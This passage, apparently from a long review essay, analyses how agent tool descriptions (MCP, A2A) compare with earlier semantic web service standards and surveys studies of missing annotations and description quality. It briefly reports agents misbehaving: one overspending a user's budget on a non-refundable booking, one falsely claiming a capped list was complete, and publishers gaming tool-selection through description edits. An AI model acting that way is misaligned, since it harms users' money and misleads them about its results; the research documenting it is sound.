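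The second graph defines all the terms and correctly identifies the invited speakers it has on record. The agent could use it to list invited speakers, but not to establish that somebody has never been one. If a past speaker's record is missing, that person ends up on the organiser's list of newcomers, with no sign of the error. More definitions wouldn't help, so the agent should choose another source.

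The publisher of the third graph has declared its set of invited speakers complete, so the agent can conclude that a researcher missing from the set has never been an invited speaker. Payne and colleagues add that the declaration must cover the major conferences in question. A graph with a contradictory schema or content that broke its rules would need repair. An agent can rarely repair somebody else's graph, so it would probably have to choose another source in that case too.

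The diagnosis prevents wasted effort, such as looking for better definitions when the problem is incomplete records. But as the paper notes, the example does not isolate the effect of the completeness declaration, because the third graph also has a richer schema language. A fourth graph, identical to the second except for the declaration, would have isolated it.

The grounding formula is also more lenient than the idea behind it. `Researcher` counts as grounded in the first graph because the schema declares the name, even though the schema has no rule about who is a researcher. The publisher could raise *G* from 0.5 to 1 by declaring the other three names without defining any of them.

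Finally, the test covers only the terms someone put in the task. The organiser asked for people who had *recently* published on *knowledge engineering* and had not spoken at a *major* conference. None of these three qualifications is among the six terms, so a graph with no dates or topics could pass.

### From knowledge graphs to ordinary tools

Payne and colleagues have not yet tried the framework on real graphs or measured whether it helps agents plan. Their remark about MCP does not show that the four dimensions work for tools in general.

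The calculations mostly do not transfer to MCP tools, because an MCP output schema has no rules from which a program could work out that one term can be defined using others. *G* therefore cannot be computed for `find_interactions`. The question behind *G* still matters, because an agent could receive a valid answer about the wrong substance. One of the biological databases in the study by Singh and colleagues returns similar matches instead of exact ones, and its search could not distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it.

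The experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a formal schema is often unnecessary. One tool accepted only two-letter language codes, which were undocumented, yet every model wrote `en` or `fr` without help because the codes are a public standard. A publisher can therefore make some terms clear to a model by using a vocabulary the model can already use. Where no such vocabulary exists, an explicit list of accepted terms works nearly as well.

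The completeness part of *R* applies almost unchanged to ordinary tools. It requires only a statement of what the source covers and whether the tool may cut the list short, with no logic. Singh and colleagues describe an agent that claimed a capped list from a database of microscope images was complete, which is the same problem as in the second graph. The part about inference also applies. If `find_interactions` does not connect a brand name with its generic equivalent, or warfarin with anticoagulants in general, the agent has to make those connections itself and run more queries.

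The framework doesn't account for time or actions, both of which matter for tools. *R* has no part for time, so a completeness declaration that was true last year still passes the test today. The framework is about retrieving knowledge, but many tools take actions. When `submit_prescription` returns "submitted", the agent may conclude that the server accepted the request, but not that the pharmacy has received the order.

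### Does a tool's answer count as an observation?

Suppose that `find_interactions` has no database, and its server instead passes the two drug names to another language model and returns the reply. The tool definition would be equally valid, and the calling agent would receive the answer in the same format. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that agent systems routinely treat such a reply as an observation of the world merely because it came from a tool. They call this *semantic laundering* because it makes a weak claim appear well supported.

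They define the support for a claim as the observations behind it together with the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. A step adds support only if it brings in new observations or new rules that someone has independently validated. Calling a tool does not by itself do either. They therefore sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform observations in a fixed way. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system should not count as observations.

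Romanchuk and Bondar also offer what they call a theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It assumes that a system treats the agent's statements and tool outputs as the same kind of thing, that it accepts every tool result as an observation, and that text from language models can affect how confidently it asserts a claim. When an agent sends a claim to a tool that consults a second model, the system accepts the second model's opinion as an observation and uses it to raise the claim's status. They conclude that the claim has helped to justify itself, and that a better second model would not solve the problem.

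The basic point is sound, because delivering an answer through a tool call adds no evidence for it. But the theorem goes too far when it infers that two claims come from the same process because they are of the same type. A second doctor's opinion is the same type of thing as the first's, yet patients can reasonably seek one. Its value depends on whether the second doctor has seen other evidence or tends to make different mistakes. Similarly, a second copy of a model with the same prompt adds little, but a different model that has read the patient's file brings in new observations, which add support by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition.

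Agents also question some tool results, whatever label the surrounding software gives them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for explicit errors. They also raised a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% is general suspicion. The gap between 58.8% and 26.8% still shows that agents can often detect a bad result without an error message.

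The observer class is the least convincing part of the argument. Romanchuk and Bondar write that a database query "returns actual external world state". But the directory that returned no vice presidents was a database, and it contained tens of thousands of them. A query returns what the server finds when it interprets the request and searches records that someone made earlier, perhaps incompletely. Those records may also come from a generator. Programs that extract facts from text fill many knowledge graphs, and Razniewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best of these programs found only 75% of the facts in a popular test. If a language model filled a drug database last year, a query today returns the model's guesses as records, and an "observer" label would make them look like observed facts.

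A class label would still identify the simplest case, in which `find_interactions` is only a language model. To conclude more than that, an agent needs to know where the records came from, what they cover and how old they are. A generator that quoted the relevant passage from a reference work, with the edition and page, could give an agent better grounds for a conclusion than a database that returned an empty list.

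## How did earlier web service standards let software judge a service in advance?

Software companies faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when they began publishing *web services*, functions that other companies' programs could call over the internet. They usually described a service in a file written in the Web Services Description Language (WSDL). According to the online reference Cover Pages, a WSDL file has an abstract part, which lists the service's operations and the messages that go in and out of each, and a concrete part, which gives the message format, protocol and network address. According to *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a program could use the file to generate or validate messages, and publishers could add comments for human readers.

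A WSDL file contains close to what an MCP tool definition contains, and it has much the same gaps. In *Web Service Semantics* (2005), Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues objected that WSDL could not represent what a service requires or what it can do. A WSDL file for `submit_prescription` would specify three strings and a confirmation message, but it would have no formal place for the prescriber's approval.

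A program could find services by searching a registry. The main registry standard was Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), and IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public registries. Each entry held the provider's contact details, a business category and a link to the technical description. Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues argued in *Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (2002) that nobody could ask UDDI for a car-selling service, because it could search only for keywords and category codes and could not express what a service does.

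### OWL-S and the bookshop

Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004), in *OWL-S*, wanted an agent to be able to find and use a service that nobody had programmed it to call. Their descriptions are in OWL, a language for *ontologies*, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts and the relations between them. An OWL-S description has three parts:

- The **Profile** is the advertisement. It describes what the service does and what it requires, so that an agent can decide whether the service meets its needs.
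- The **Process Model** describes how a client interacts with the service, step by step, and which conditions lead to which outcomes.
- The **Grounding** gives the protocol and message formats, usually by pointing to a WSDL file. It has only its name in common with the grounding that Payne and colleagues measure, which concerns the meaning of terms.

The example in the submission is a service that sells books. For completing a sale, it lists:

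| Part | Book-selling service |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A credit card number and expiry date |
| Preconditions | The card exists and is not overdrawn |
| Outputs | A receipt |
| Effects | The buyer owns the book, and the book moves from the seller's warehouse to the buyer's address |

Inputs and outputs are information that the client and the service exchange, while preconditions and effects concern the world.

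The example is only a sketch, but it shows how easily a list of effects ends up incomplete. It omits the charge to the card, which Martin and colleagues include in a similar example elsewhere in the document. A STRIPS-style planner would treat the list as complete and plan as if the book were free.

The OWL-S developers also released sample files for Congo, a fictitious online bookshop. Vidal (2004), in lecture slides titled *OWL-S*, reproduces the description of its one-step purchase, which in outline is:

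```
ExpressCongoBuy

Inputs:          the book's ISBN
                 sign-in details

Preconditions:   AcctExists
                 CreditExists

If BookInStock:
    Output:      OrderShippedOutput
    Effect:      OrderShippedEffect

If BookOutOfStock:
    Output:      BookOutOfStockOutput
```

An agent could learn from this, before calling, that a successful call may not produce a book. An MCP output schema can describe both replies, but it can't connect either of them to what the shop has in stock.

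OWL-S could also express preconditions about the agent's own knowledge. In one sample formula, an agent must know a card's number before sending it to a service. In 2026, Payne and colleagues criticized MCP descriptions for leaving out what an agent must already know, which OWL-S descriptions could include 22 years earlier.

The formulas could be written in any of several logical languages, including PDDL. OWL-S stored them as blocks of text that ordinary software for the format skipped, so a program needed a special parser to use them.

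OWL-S did not require a service's Profile to agree with its Process Model. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that advertises as a travel agent but has the Process Model of a bookseller. Agents would select it to book a trip, and it would ask them for ISBNs. A service's publisher could also leave things out of the Profile deliberately. For example, a bookseller might advertise buying but not browsing, to discourage visitors who don't intend to buy.

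### How a matchmaker compares a request with a Profile

A *matchmaker* is a program that compares requests with advertisements. Paolucci and colleagues built one for DAML-S, the predecessor of OWL-S, and attached it to a UDDI registry. The requester writes a Profile for an imaginary service that would meet its needs.

In their example, the request is for a service that takes a `Price` and returns a `Sedan`. A real service advertises that it takes a `Price` and returns a `Car`. The ontology states that sedans, station wagons and SUVs are kinds of car, and that cars and buses are kinds of vehicle. The matchmaker proceeds as follows:

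1. For each output in the request, it looks for the closest output in the advertisement. `Sedan` is a direct subclass of `Car`, so it rates this pair "exact".
2. It takes the weakest of these ratings as the rating for the outputs as a whole. If a requested output has no match at all, it rejects the service.
3. It compares the inputs in the opposite direction, because the requester has to supply everything the service needs. `Price` matches `Price`, so this is also exact.
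4. It ranks the services it has accepted by their outputs, and uses the inputs only to break ties.

There are four degrees of match:

| Requested output | Advertised output | Degree | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sedan` | `Car` | Exact | The concepts are the same, or the requested one is a direct subclass |
| `Sedan` | `Vehicle` | Plug-in | The advertised concept is broader, so the service probably offers some sedans |
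| `Vehicle` | `Car` | Subsumes | The advertised concept is narrower, so the service meets only part of the request |
| `Sedan` | `Bus` | Fail | Neither concept includes the other |

`Sedan` and `Car` count as an exact match because Paolucci and colleagues assume that a provider who advertises cars commits to offering every direct subtype of car, and that one with only station wagons would say so. A provider who has only station wagons but advertises cars anyway therefore gets the highest rank when someone requests a sedan. The ranking does penalise bigger exaggerations, since a provider who claims to sell every kind of vehicle drops to "plug-in".

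A more serious weakness is that the algorithm ignores preconditions and effects, although the Profile has both. Paolucci and colleagues call the advertised service a car-selling service, but say it takes a price and reports which car the customer could buy for that price. A service that only reports this and one that completes the sale could have the same inputs and outputs, and the matchmaker would rate both as exact matches. For the same reason, it could not distinguish a tool that saves a prescription as a draft from one that sends it to a pharmacy.

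### Goals and mediators in WSMO

De Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005), in *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)*, proposed an alternative that describes what a user wants separately from what any service offers. The user's side is a *goal*, and the service's side is a *capability*. A capability has four kinds of condition, which Arroyo, Cimpian and colleagues (2005), in *Web Service Modeling Ontology Primer*, illustrate with a service that sells travel tickets:

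| | Information | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | *Precondition*: a request for a trip that starts in Austria, with the traveller's and card's details | *Assumption*: the card is valid and is one of two accepted brands |
| After the call | *Postcondition*: a reservation with a ticket for that trip | *Effect*: the card's balance falls by the price of the ticket |

WSMO's "precondition" is therefore narrower than the usual one, which covers both cells in the first row. The split is useful because it separates the information a caller must supply from facts that the caller or the service may have to check elsewhere.

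In the example, a user wants to travel from Innsbruck to Venice on 15 June 2005. The goal includes the two cities but omits the date, because services rarely advertise that they sell tickets only for certain days. A match therefore shows that the service sells this kind of ticket, but even with such a detailed description, the agent has to call the service to find out whether it has one for 15 June. The description also shows that the service makes a temporary reservation if it has a ticket, then waits for the card details, and confirms the reservation only if the card is valid. The agent can therefore tell before calling that the first step is safe.

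WSMO's other distinctive idea is the *mediator*, a component that resolves mismatches between two parts of the system. It has four types:

- One type connects two ontologies. In the ticket example, it lets the travel vocabulary use definitions of people from an ontology in another language.
- Another connects two goals, such as reserving a ticket for any trip and reserving one from Innsbruck to Venice.
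- A third connects a service to a goal that it fulfils, wholly or partly.
- The last connects two services, such as the ticket seller and a card company's payment service.

Only one of the four sample mediators in the *Primer*, the one for ontologies, names a program that does the conversion. Arroyo and colleagues admit that nobody had yet defined how mediators between goals would work. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, published both OWL-S and WSMO without endorsing them. In its *Team Comment on Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) Submission* (2005), it wrote that mediators seemed to be the essential contribution and that the documents gave little detail about them.

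WSMO also partly provided for epistemic assumptions. Its recommended properties for a service include *accuracy*, meaning the error rate, and *coverage*, which can specify a place, a period or a jurisdiction. The publisher of `find_interactions` could have used *coverage* to state that the database covers drugs on sale in Austria up to 2005. An agent would still not know whether the records within that scope were complete.

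### Why did adoption fail?

Work on OWL-S and WSMO stopped around 2008. Polleres and colleagues report that both remained largely academic, partly because formal descriptions took so much effort to write. Axel Polleres was an editor of the WSMO submission, so this is partly an insider's account. Because few descriptions existed, the registries and engines meant to use them mostly remained prototypes, which probably gave people little reason to write more. The large companies' public UDDI registries seem to have closed before 2010.

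Evidence from the time shows that the descriptions were hard to write. Vidal told students in 2004 that WSDL files could be generated directly from a program's code, whereas OWL-S needed extra work from the programmer. DAML's *OWL-S 1.1 Release* lists five files for the Congo bookshop alone. Oberle (2004) reported on a W3C mailing list that it took "almost a week" to get the Congo example through a validator. Many of the fixes were for references to names that did not exist. Zhao (2005) posted further likely errors to the same list. For instance, the precondition about the buyer's credit relied on a property called `creditNumber` that nobody had defined.

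The WSMO *Primer* contains a subtler error. Its text says that starting in Austria is necessary and sufficient for a trip to count as a "trip from Austria", but its formula makes this only a necessary condition. A reasoner given a trip that started in Innsbruck could not conclude from this formula that the ticket service's precondition was true. The people who designed the languages wrote these examples to showcase them, and an ordinary company would presumably have done worse.

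But some people at the time saw different obstacles. Camara Melgosa (2004), who was working on an EU-funded project that hoped to use semantic web services, wrote that the ordinary layer beneath them was still incomplete and had many problems unrelated to semantics. W3C asked the WSMO team for real use cases showing which problems the framework was meant to solve, and criticised the team for working in isolation from W3C standards, with no connection to WSDL. If the main problems were lack of demand and a poor fit with existing systems, descriptions that were easier to write would not have made semantic web services succeed.

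UDDI's fate supports this second explanation. A UDDI entry needed no logic and took fairly little effort to write, yet the public registries still closed. WSDL is still used to some extent, especially in regulated industries. A company that has already chosen its supplier can read the documentation or phone someone, so it has little use for software that finds suppliers. The work involved in formal descriptions explains why so few people wrote them, but companies do take on demanding work when they need the result.

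The attempts to make descriptions lighter are consistent with either explanation. The OWL-S submission, published by W3C in 2004, suggested a new working group for semantic web services. A later W3C standard, SAWSDL, took many of its ideas from the proposal by Akkiraju and colleagues. With SAWSDL, a publisher can add references to concepts to an existing WSDL file instead of building a separate model of the whole service.

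### The comparison with MCP and Agent2Agent

Polleres and colleagues compare these standards with MCP and with Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google through which agents publish "cards" listing their skills and send each other tasks. All of them exchange messages in broadly similar ways. The differences are in the other four areas:

| Task | OWL-S and WSMO | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Formal capabilities, with preconditions and effects | Prose, with schemas or content types for the data |
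| Discovery | A reasoner matches goals with capabilities | A model chooses from a fixed set |
| Composition | A planner builds a sequence from preconditions and effects | A model plans, often one step at a time |
| Mediation | Explicit mediators or mediation services | A model converts between formats and terms as it goes |

By this comparison, MCP's descriptions are closer to WSDL than to OWL-S. The comparison uses the 2025 versions of both protocols, and its remark that a fixed set of tools makes discovery trivial is now dated. Online marketplaces now list many MCP servers, so an agent searching for a tool has the problem UDDI was meant to solve. Polleres and colleagues themselves judged the new registries less developed than UDDI.

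### Do language models remove the obstacle?

Polleres and colleagues conclude that language models have automated discovery, composition and mediation to an extent that earlier systems could not, but with less transparency and control. Although their short paper accompanies a talk and reports no experiments, the claim about automation is hard to dispute, since a model can match "sedan" with "car" without an ontology. Klusch, Fries and Sycara had already found, in *OWLS-MX*, that much simpler text comparison could significantly improve logic-based matching. Their matchmaker compared the words in two descriptions when the logical comparison failed, which suggests that logic alone had been rejecting useful services.

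Models also make descriptions easier to write. Many of the errors that Oberle and Zhao found were misspelt or undefined names, which a model could fix in minutes with the help of a validator. Judging by the tool specifications that Tang and colleagues collected, prose descriptions, at least, no longer seem scarce.

However, writing the notation was only part of the work. Somebody also has to know whether a new prescription cancels the old one. A model can translate the sentence "Submit a prescription for a patient" into logic, but that sentence doesn't include the rule. If the model guesses, its formula will look exactly like one written by pharmacy developers who knew the rule. The model would need another source for it, such as the server's code or a record of earlier calls.

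The worry about hidden mismatches is also justified. Suppose a doctor's note prescribes 20 mg a day, split into two doses, and the pharmacy tool's `dose` argument means a single dose. In WSMO, a mediator between the two vocabularies would contain the conversion. A pharmacist could check it once, and any correction would apply to every later call. A language model writes "10 mg" or "20 mg" directly into the argument. That value may well be right, but the server accepts either one, and there is no conversion rule to inspect.

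The mediator would have helped only if both sides had defined what they meant by a dose and somebody had written the conversion, and the history of WSMO suggests that usually nobody would have written it. Where no mediator exists, a language model can still make a sensible guess from context, which will nearly always be right for ordinary differences of wording. Guessing is dangerous when the two descriptions don't contain enough information to settle the question. Paolucci and colleagues' matchmaker rejects a service when it finds no relation between the concepts, so the developer at least learns that something is missing, whereas a model can fill the same gap with a plausible assumption and call the service.

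Making descriptions easier to write also doesn't prevent deliberate omissions. A bookseller who left browsing out of an OWL-S Profile to keep casual visitors away would have the same reason to leave it out of an MCP description.

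## How much do published tool catalogues leave out, and does it change what agents do?

An omission from a tool's description matters more if the tool sends emails than if it reads the weather, and tools that take actions are common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

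| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The download column is a rough guide to tool use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and counts each server download as one use of every tool on that server, whether or not an agent ever calls them. Still, action tools rose steeply, from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because developers installed more servers that control a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. In medicine, the tools typically process images and do not authorise prescriptions, so `submit_prescription` would still be unusual in a public catalogue.

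Even by the lower figure, about 64,000 of the tools in Stein's collection change something.

### How many tools carry annotations?

MCP's four behavioural hints are the only standard fields in which a publisher can warn of such changes. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool definitions of all 9,234 servers with a remote address in the official MCP registry (*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, 2026). They received 98,291 definitions from 4,838 servers, and 74.0% of the definitions had at least one hint. But one publisher accounts for 44,227 of the definitions and fills in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share falls to 52.8%.

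Annotation rates are lower in other samples. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 41.2% of 2,766 tools had annotations, and in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 17.5% of 1,856 did. Of the 194 servers with tools in the random draw, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, so annotation seems to depend on the developer's habits or the template, and little on how risky a particular tool is. The rate was higher, 58.5%, in a hand-picked sample of servers, because well-known servers tend to have annotations. Studies that use only well-known servers will therefore overstate how complete the catalogues are.

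The hint about destructive changes is the least useful. Trofimov and Novikov found it on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools also claimed to be read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% declared that they could destroy something. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), human coders reviewed 1,519 tools from 40 randomly chosen MCP code repositories and judged 319 of them, or 21%, to be destructive. The two samples differ, and the definitions of "destructive" may differ too, so these figures can't establish how many publishers leave destructive tools undeclared. Still, sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

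The protocol's defaults are cautious, so the main problem with missing hints is too many warnings. A user who has to confirm every call will probably stop reading the confirmations.

### What do the descriptions leave out?

Almost every tool in the random draw had a description (2,759 of 2,766), and none had an invalid schema. How much the descriptions contain matters more, and two studies from 2026 graded them. Both call a defect a "smell", a software engineering term for a sign of poor quality that may not be an error.

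In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools from 103 servers that earlier research had used, as they stood in August 2025. They drew up a six-item rubric from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, mostly tutorials, blog posts and online discussions. Three small language models from different companies then scored each description from 1 to 5 on every item. A description failed an item if its average score was below 3, so one low score could be enough to fail it. An Airbnb search tool, for example, failed the purpose item with scores of 3, 2 and 3.

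| Item | Tools that failed | What earns a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 89.8% | A vague or incomplete statement of limits |
| Usage guidelines | 89.3% | Text that implies when to use the tool |
| Parameters | 84.3% | Basic information about the parameters |
| Length and completeness | 79.1% | Two or three fairly complete sentences |
| Examples | 77.9% | As much explanation as example |
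| Purpose | 56.0% | A basic explanation of what the tool does |

Of the tools, 97.1% failed at least one item. Official servers, from companies such as PayPal and GitHub, showed no statistically significant advantage over those from volunteers. PayPal's invoice tool had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure overstates the problem. If a publisher explains the parameters only in the input schema, the rubric gives the lowest score for parameters, even though the model also receives the schema. It also fails any one-sentence description, even if one sentence is enough. The result for limitations is harder to dismiss, because even a vague statement would have passed and nine in ten tools didn't have one. But the graders saw only the definition, so they couldn't tell whether a tool had no limits worth mentioning or its publisher had left them out.

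Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, avoided that problem by comparing descriptions with code. They collected 10,831 servers from five public sites in March 2025 and extracted each tool's description together with the function behind it. The small OpenAI model gpt-4o-mini listed the problems it found in each pair and sorted them into categories, which the researchers then matched by hand to four standards from the literature on software documentation. The result was 18 kinds of smell, including these:

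| Standard | Smell | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Tool name repeated elsewhere | 7,894 |
| Functionality | No conditions for when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Accuracy | Wrong meaning for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Accuracy | Unclear boundaries | 1,137 |
| Accuracy | Undeclared behaviour | 931 |
| Completeness | No description of return values | 3,093 |
| Completeness | Missing side effects | 773 |
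| Conciseness | Irrelevant details | 2,904 |

Wang and colleagues equate the 7,894 repeated names with 73% of the servers. By the same reckoning, missing side effects come to about 7%. That percentage is only approximate, because the paper switches between counting servers, tools and cases. It also reports no check of the model's labels against human ones. (Some of these smells are descriptions that contradict the code, which is a different fault from leaving something out.)

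Seven percent is probably too low, because the model had to find the side effect in the tool's code, and often it isn't there. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) summarises an earlier study which found that 92% of the tools on 116 official servers only pass the call on to an existing web service. If `submit_prescription` worked like that, its code would contain one request to the pharmacy's system. The cancellation and the insurer's bill would happen inside that system, where neither gpt-4o-mini nor a human reader of the code could see them.

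### Which omissions has nobody counted?

Neither rubric was designed around preconditions, side effects and epistemic assumptions, and the overlap is only partial.

| What the agent needs | Nearest items in Hasan and colleagues | Nearest items in Wang and colleagues | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Usage guidelines, limitations | Conditions for use | Approvals, earlier steps, quotas |
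| Side effects | None | Missing side effects, undeclared behaviour | Effects outside the server's code |
| Epistemic assumptions | Limitations | Return values, unclear boundaries | Completeness, age and origin of the data |

Usage guidelines are a poor substitute for preconditions. "Use this tool when the user wants to order a prescribed drug" would score well as a usage guideline, but it omits that a licensed prescriber must have approved the dose. An agent can use the guideline to choose between tools, but it needs the precondition to judge whether to call the chosen one now.

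The limitations item comes closest to covering an epistemic assumption. Its top score requires a description to state what the tool does not return and where its scope ends. The publisher of `find_interactions` could largely meet that requirement by writing that the database excludes herbal remedies. But the item also covers caps on file size and the precision of a calculator, so the 89.8% does not measure the share of tools that leave out their coverage. Nobody seems to have counted how many descriptions of search tools state how complete or recent the source is, or how many tools have an unpublished precondition. The second count would be harder to produce because someone would have to find out what each tool really requires.

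Both samples are also old for such a young protocol. Chidambaram and colleagues counted 33,319 MCP-related repositories in June 2026. Nearly half came from a second wave of growth, in which new repositories peaked that March. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Language models write documentation readily, so newer descriptions may well be longer. Without an exact replication, it is unclear whether they are also more informative, but the *Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* paper, from July 2026, gives reason for doubt. It classes 65% of descriptions as stating only the tool's basic function, and 7% as containing any security information.

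### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A better description could change which tool an agent selects, whether it calls that tool correctly, or whether it completes the task. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent selects suitable tools and both its booking calls succeed, but it still fails the task. It has 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel simultaneously. The trip is now over budget, so the agent cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable. The user has paid for a flight and has nowhere to stay. If the flight tool's definition had mentioned refunds, the agent would have had a reason to check both prices before booking anything.

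Wang and colleagues measured only tool selection, while Hasan and colleagues measured task completion. The clearest evidence on correct calls comes from Li and colleagues' department filter experiment, where publishing the accepted terms eliminated the failures. A call can also be valid but wasteful. Hasan and colleagues describe a stock-price tool whose description mentioned a "start" and an "end" without naming the arguments or giving a date format. In their scenario, the model therefore downloads several years of prices to answer a question about one month.

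None of these outcomes measures harm an agent causes while working on a task. If an agent completes a task but also triggers an unwanted charge, a benchmark will record a success unless it includes a check for that charge.

### Does a better description get a tool selected?

Wang and colleagues tested their four standards one at a time. For ten types of server, they kept the code fixed and had a language model write descriptions that met or failed to meet the standard being tested. They then gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 requests, ranging from "Read file." to a detailed account of a production fault with a full file path, and recorded which tool it picked.

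| Standard | Selected when met | Selected when neglected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

Functionality mattered most for short requests, where the model had little other information. Completeness mattered more as requests became more detailed, with the difference rising from 3.6 to 8.3 points. But completeness covers parameters, return values and side effects together, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a publisher adds only the side effects. An honest warning might even make a model less likely to choose the tool. The experiment also did not test the most common smell, repeated names, because the researchers replaced every tool's name with a random identifier.

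In a second experiment, they assembled ten groups of five real servers. The servers in each group did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. They rewrote one server's descriptions in each group to meet all four standards and left the other four alone. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of requests, against the 20% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The comparison with chance may overstate the effect, because the model may already have favoured some of these servers before the rewrite. Comparing each server's share before and after the rewrite would have been fairer.

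A 72% selection rate is good for the publisher, but the benefit to the user is less clear. The five servers were supposed to be equivalent, so the model was not picking a more capable tool. Such choices are common. Tang and colleagues found at least one functional alternative for 98.5% of tools, and the alternatives often differed in security alerts and maintenance, which a well-written description may not reveal. A publisher can also raise a tool's selection rate without adding useful information. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that some edits to a description drastically increase how often models use the tool. An agent's preference for a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool fits the task.

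### Does it help the agent complete the task?

Hasan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in six fields, including finance, web search and navigation. GPT-4.1-mini did most of the writing. It could not reliably determine each tool's limits, so the researchers ran each tool on at least two tasks, one meant to succeed and one meant to fail, and gave the model the logs. One request for a share price on a single day returned no data because the tool needs two different dates. Some of the missing information came from these trial calls because the publishers had never written it down.

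Four models then attempted the tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent passed every automatic check.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Steps, original | Steps, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

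The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and field and fell in 4. All four models are well behind the best current models, which may need less of this help.

The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table because, to save money, Hasan and colleagues took the first three models' original scores from the benchmark's own paper and ran only the rewritten versions themselves. They ran Qwen3-Next-80B both ways. With the rewrites, it solved 49 tasks instead of 36, a statistically significant gain, and took fewer steps on average. However, its rewrites were shorter, without examples or explanations of parameters, because its context was too small for the full ones. The extra steps in the other three models could therefore come from the longer text, from differences between the two set-ups,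 or from both.

The evidence that rewriting can do harm is also weak. Judging by the percentages, three of the four declines amount to one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the researchers had replaced the benchmark's search server for those tasks. Some of the gains are equally small. The convincing gains are in finance, where all four models improved, from 16 or 20 tasks out of 40 to between 23 and 29.

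Extra steps are not always wasted. On one map task, an agent took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8, although that still counted as a failure. But extra steps cost money, and so do longer descriptions, which take up context whether or not the agent calls the tool. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports developers' complaints that overlong descriptions had stopped MCP tools from working, and that MCP instructions filled 40% of a prompt of about 11,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A publisher who listed every conceivable precondition would make these problems worse.

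Hasan and colleagues therefore tried shorter versions in five combinations of model and field. No single version was best everywhere, and leaving out the examples made no significant difference. With GPT-4.1 on finance, the agent succeeded on 27 of 40 tasks when descriptions contained only the purpose and usage guidelines, compared with 23 for the full rewrite. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, but the researchers looked for an explanation in the text. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included an instruction to set the end date a day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. Without that instruction, an agent could report the wrong day's price. The model that wrote the limitations section was evidently unsure, and warned of a "contradiction" that "requires disambiguation" without resolving it, which gave the agent nothing to act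 on.

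## Can a capable model infer what is missing, or find out by a trial call?

A publisher could reply that a capable model doesn't need fuller definitions. It learned about popular services such as Gmail and GitHub during training. It can follow a condition written in prose, and when it gets a call wrong, it can use the error to try again. Longer definitions also take up context, and somebody has to keep them up to date. If all this is right, the gaps in tool definitions matter less as models improve.

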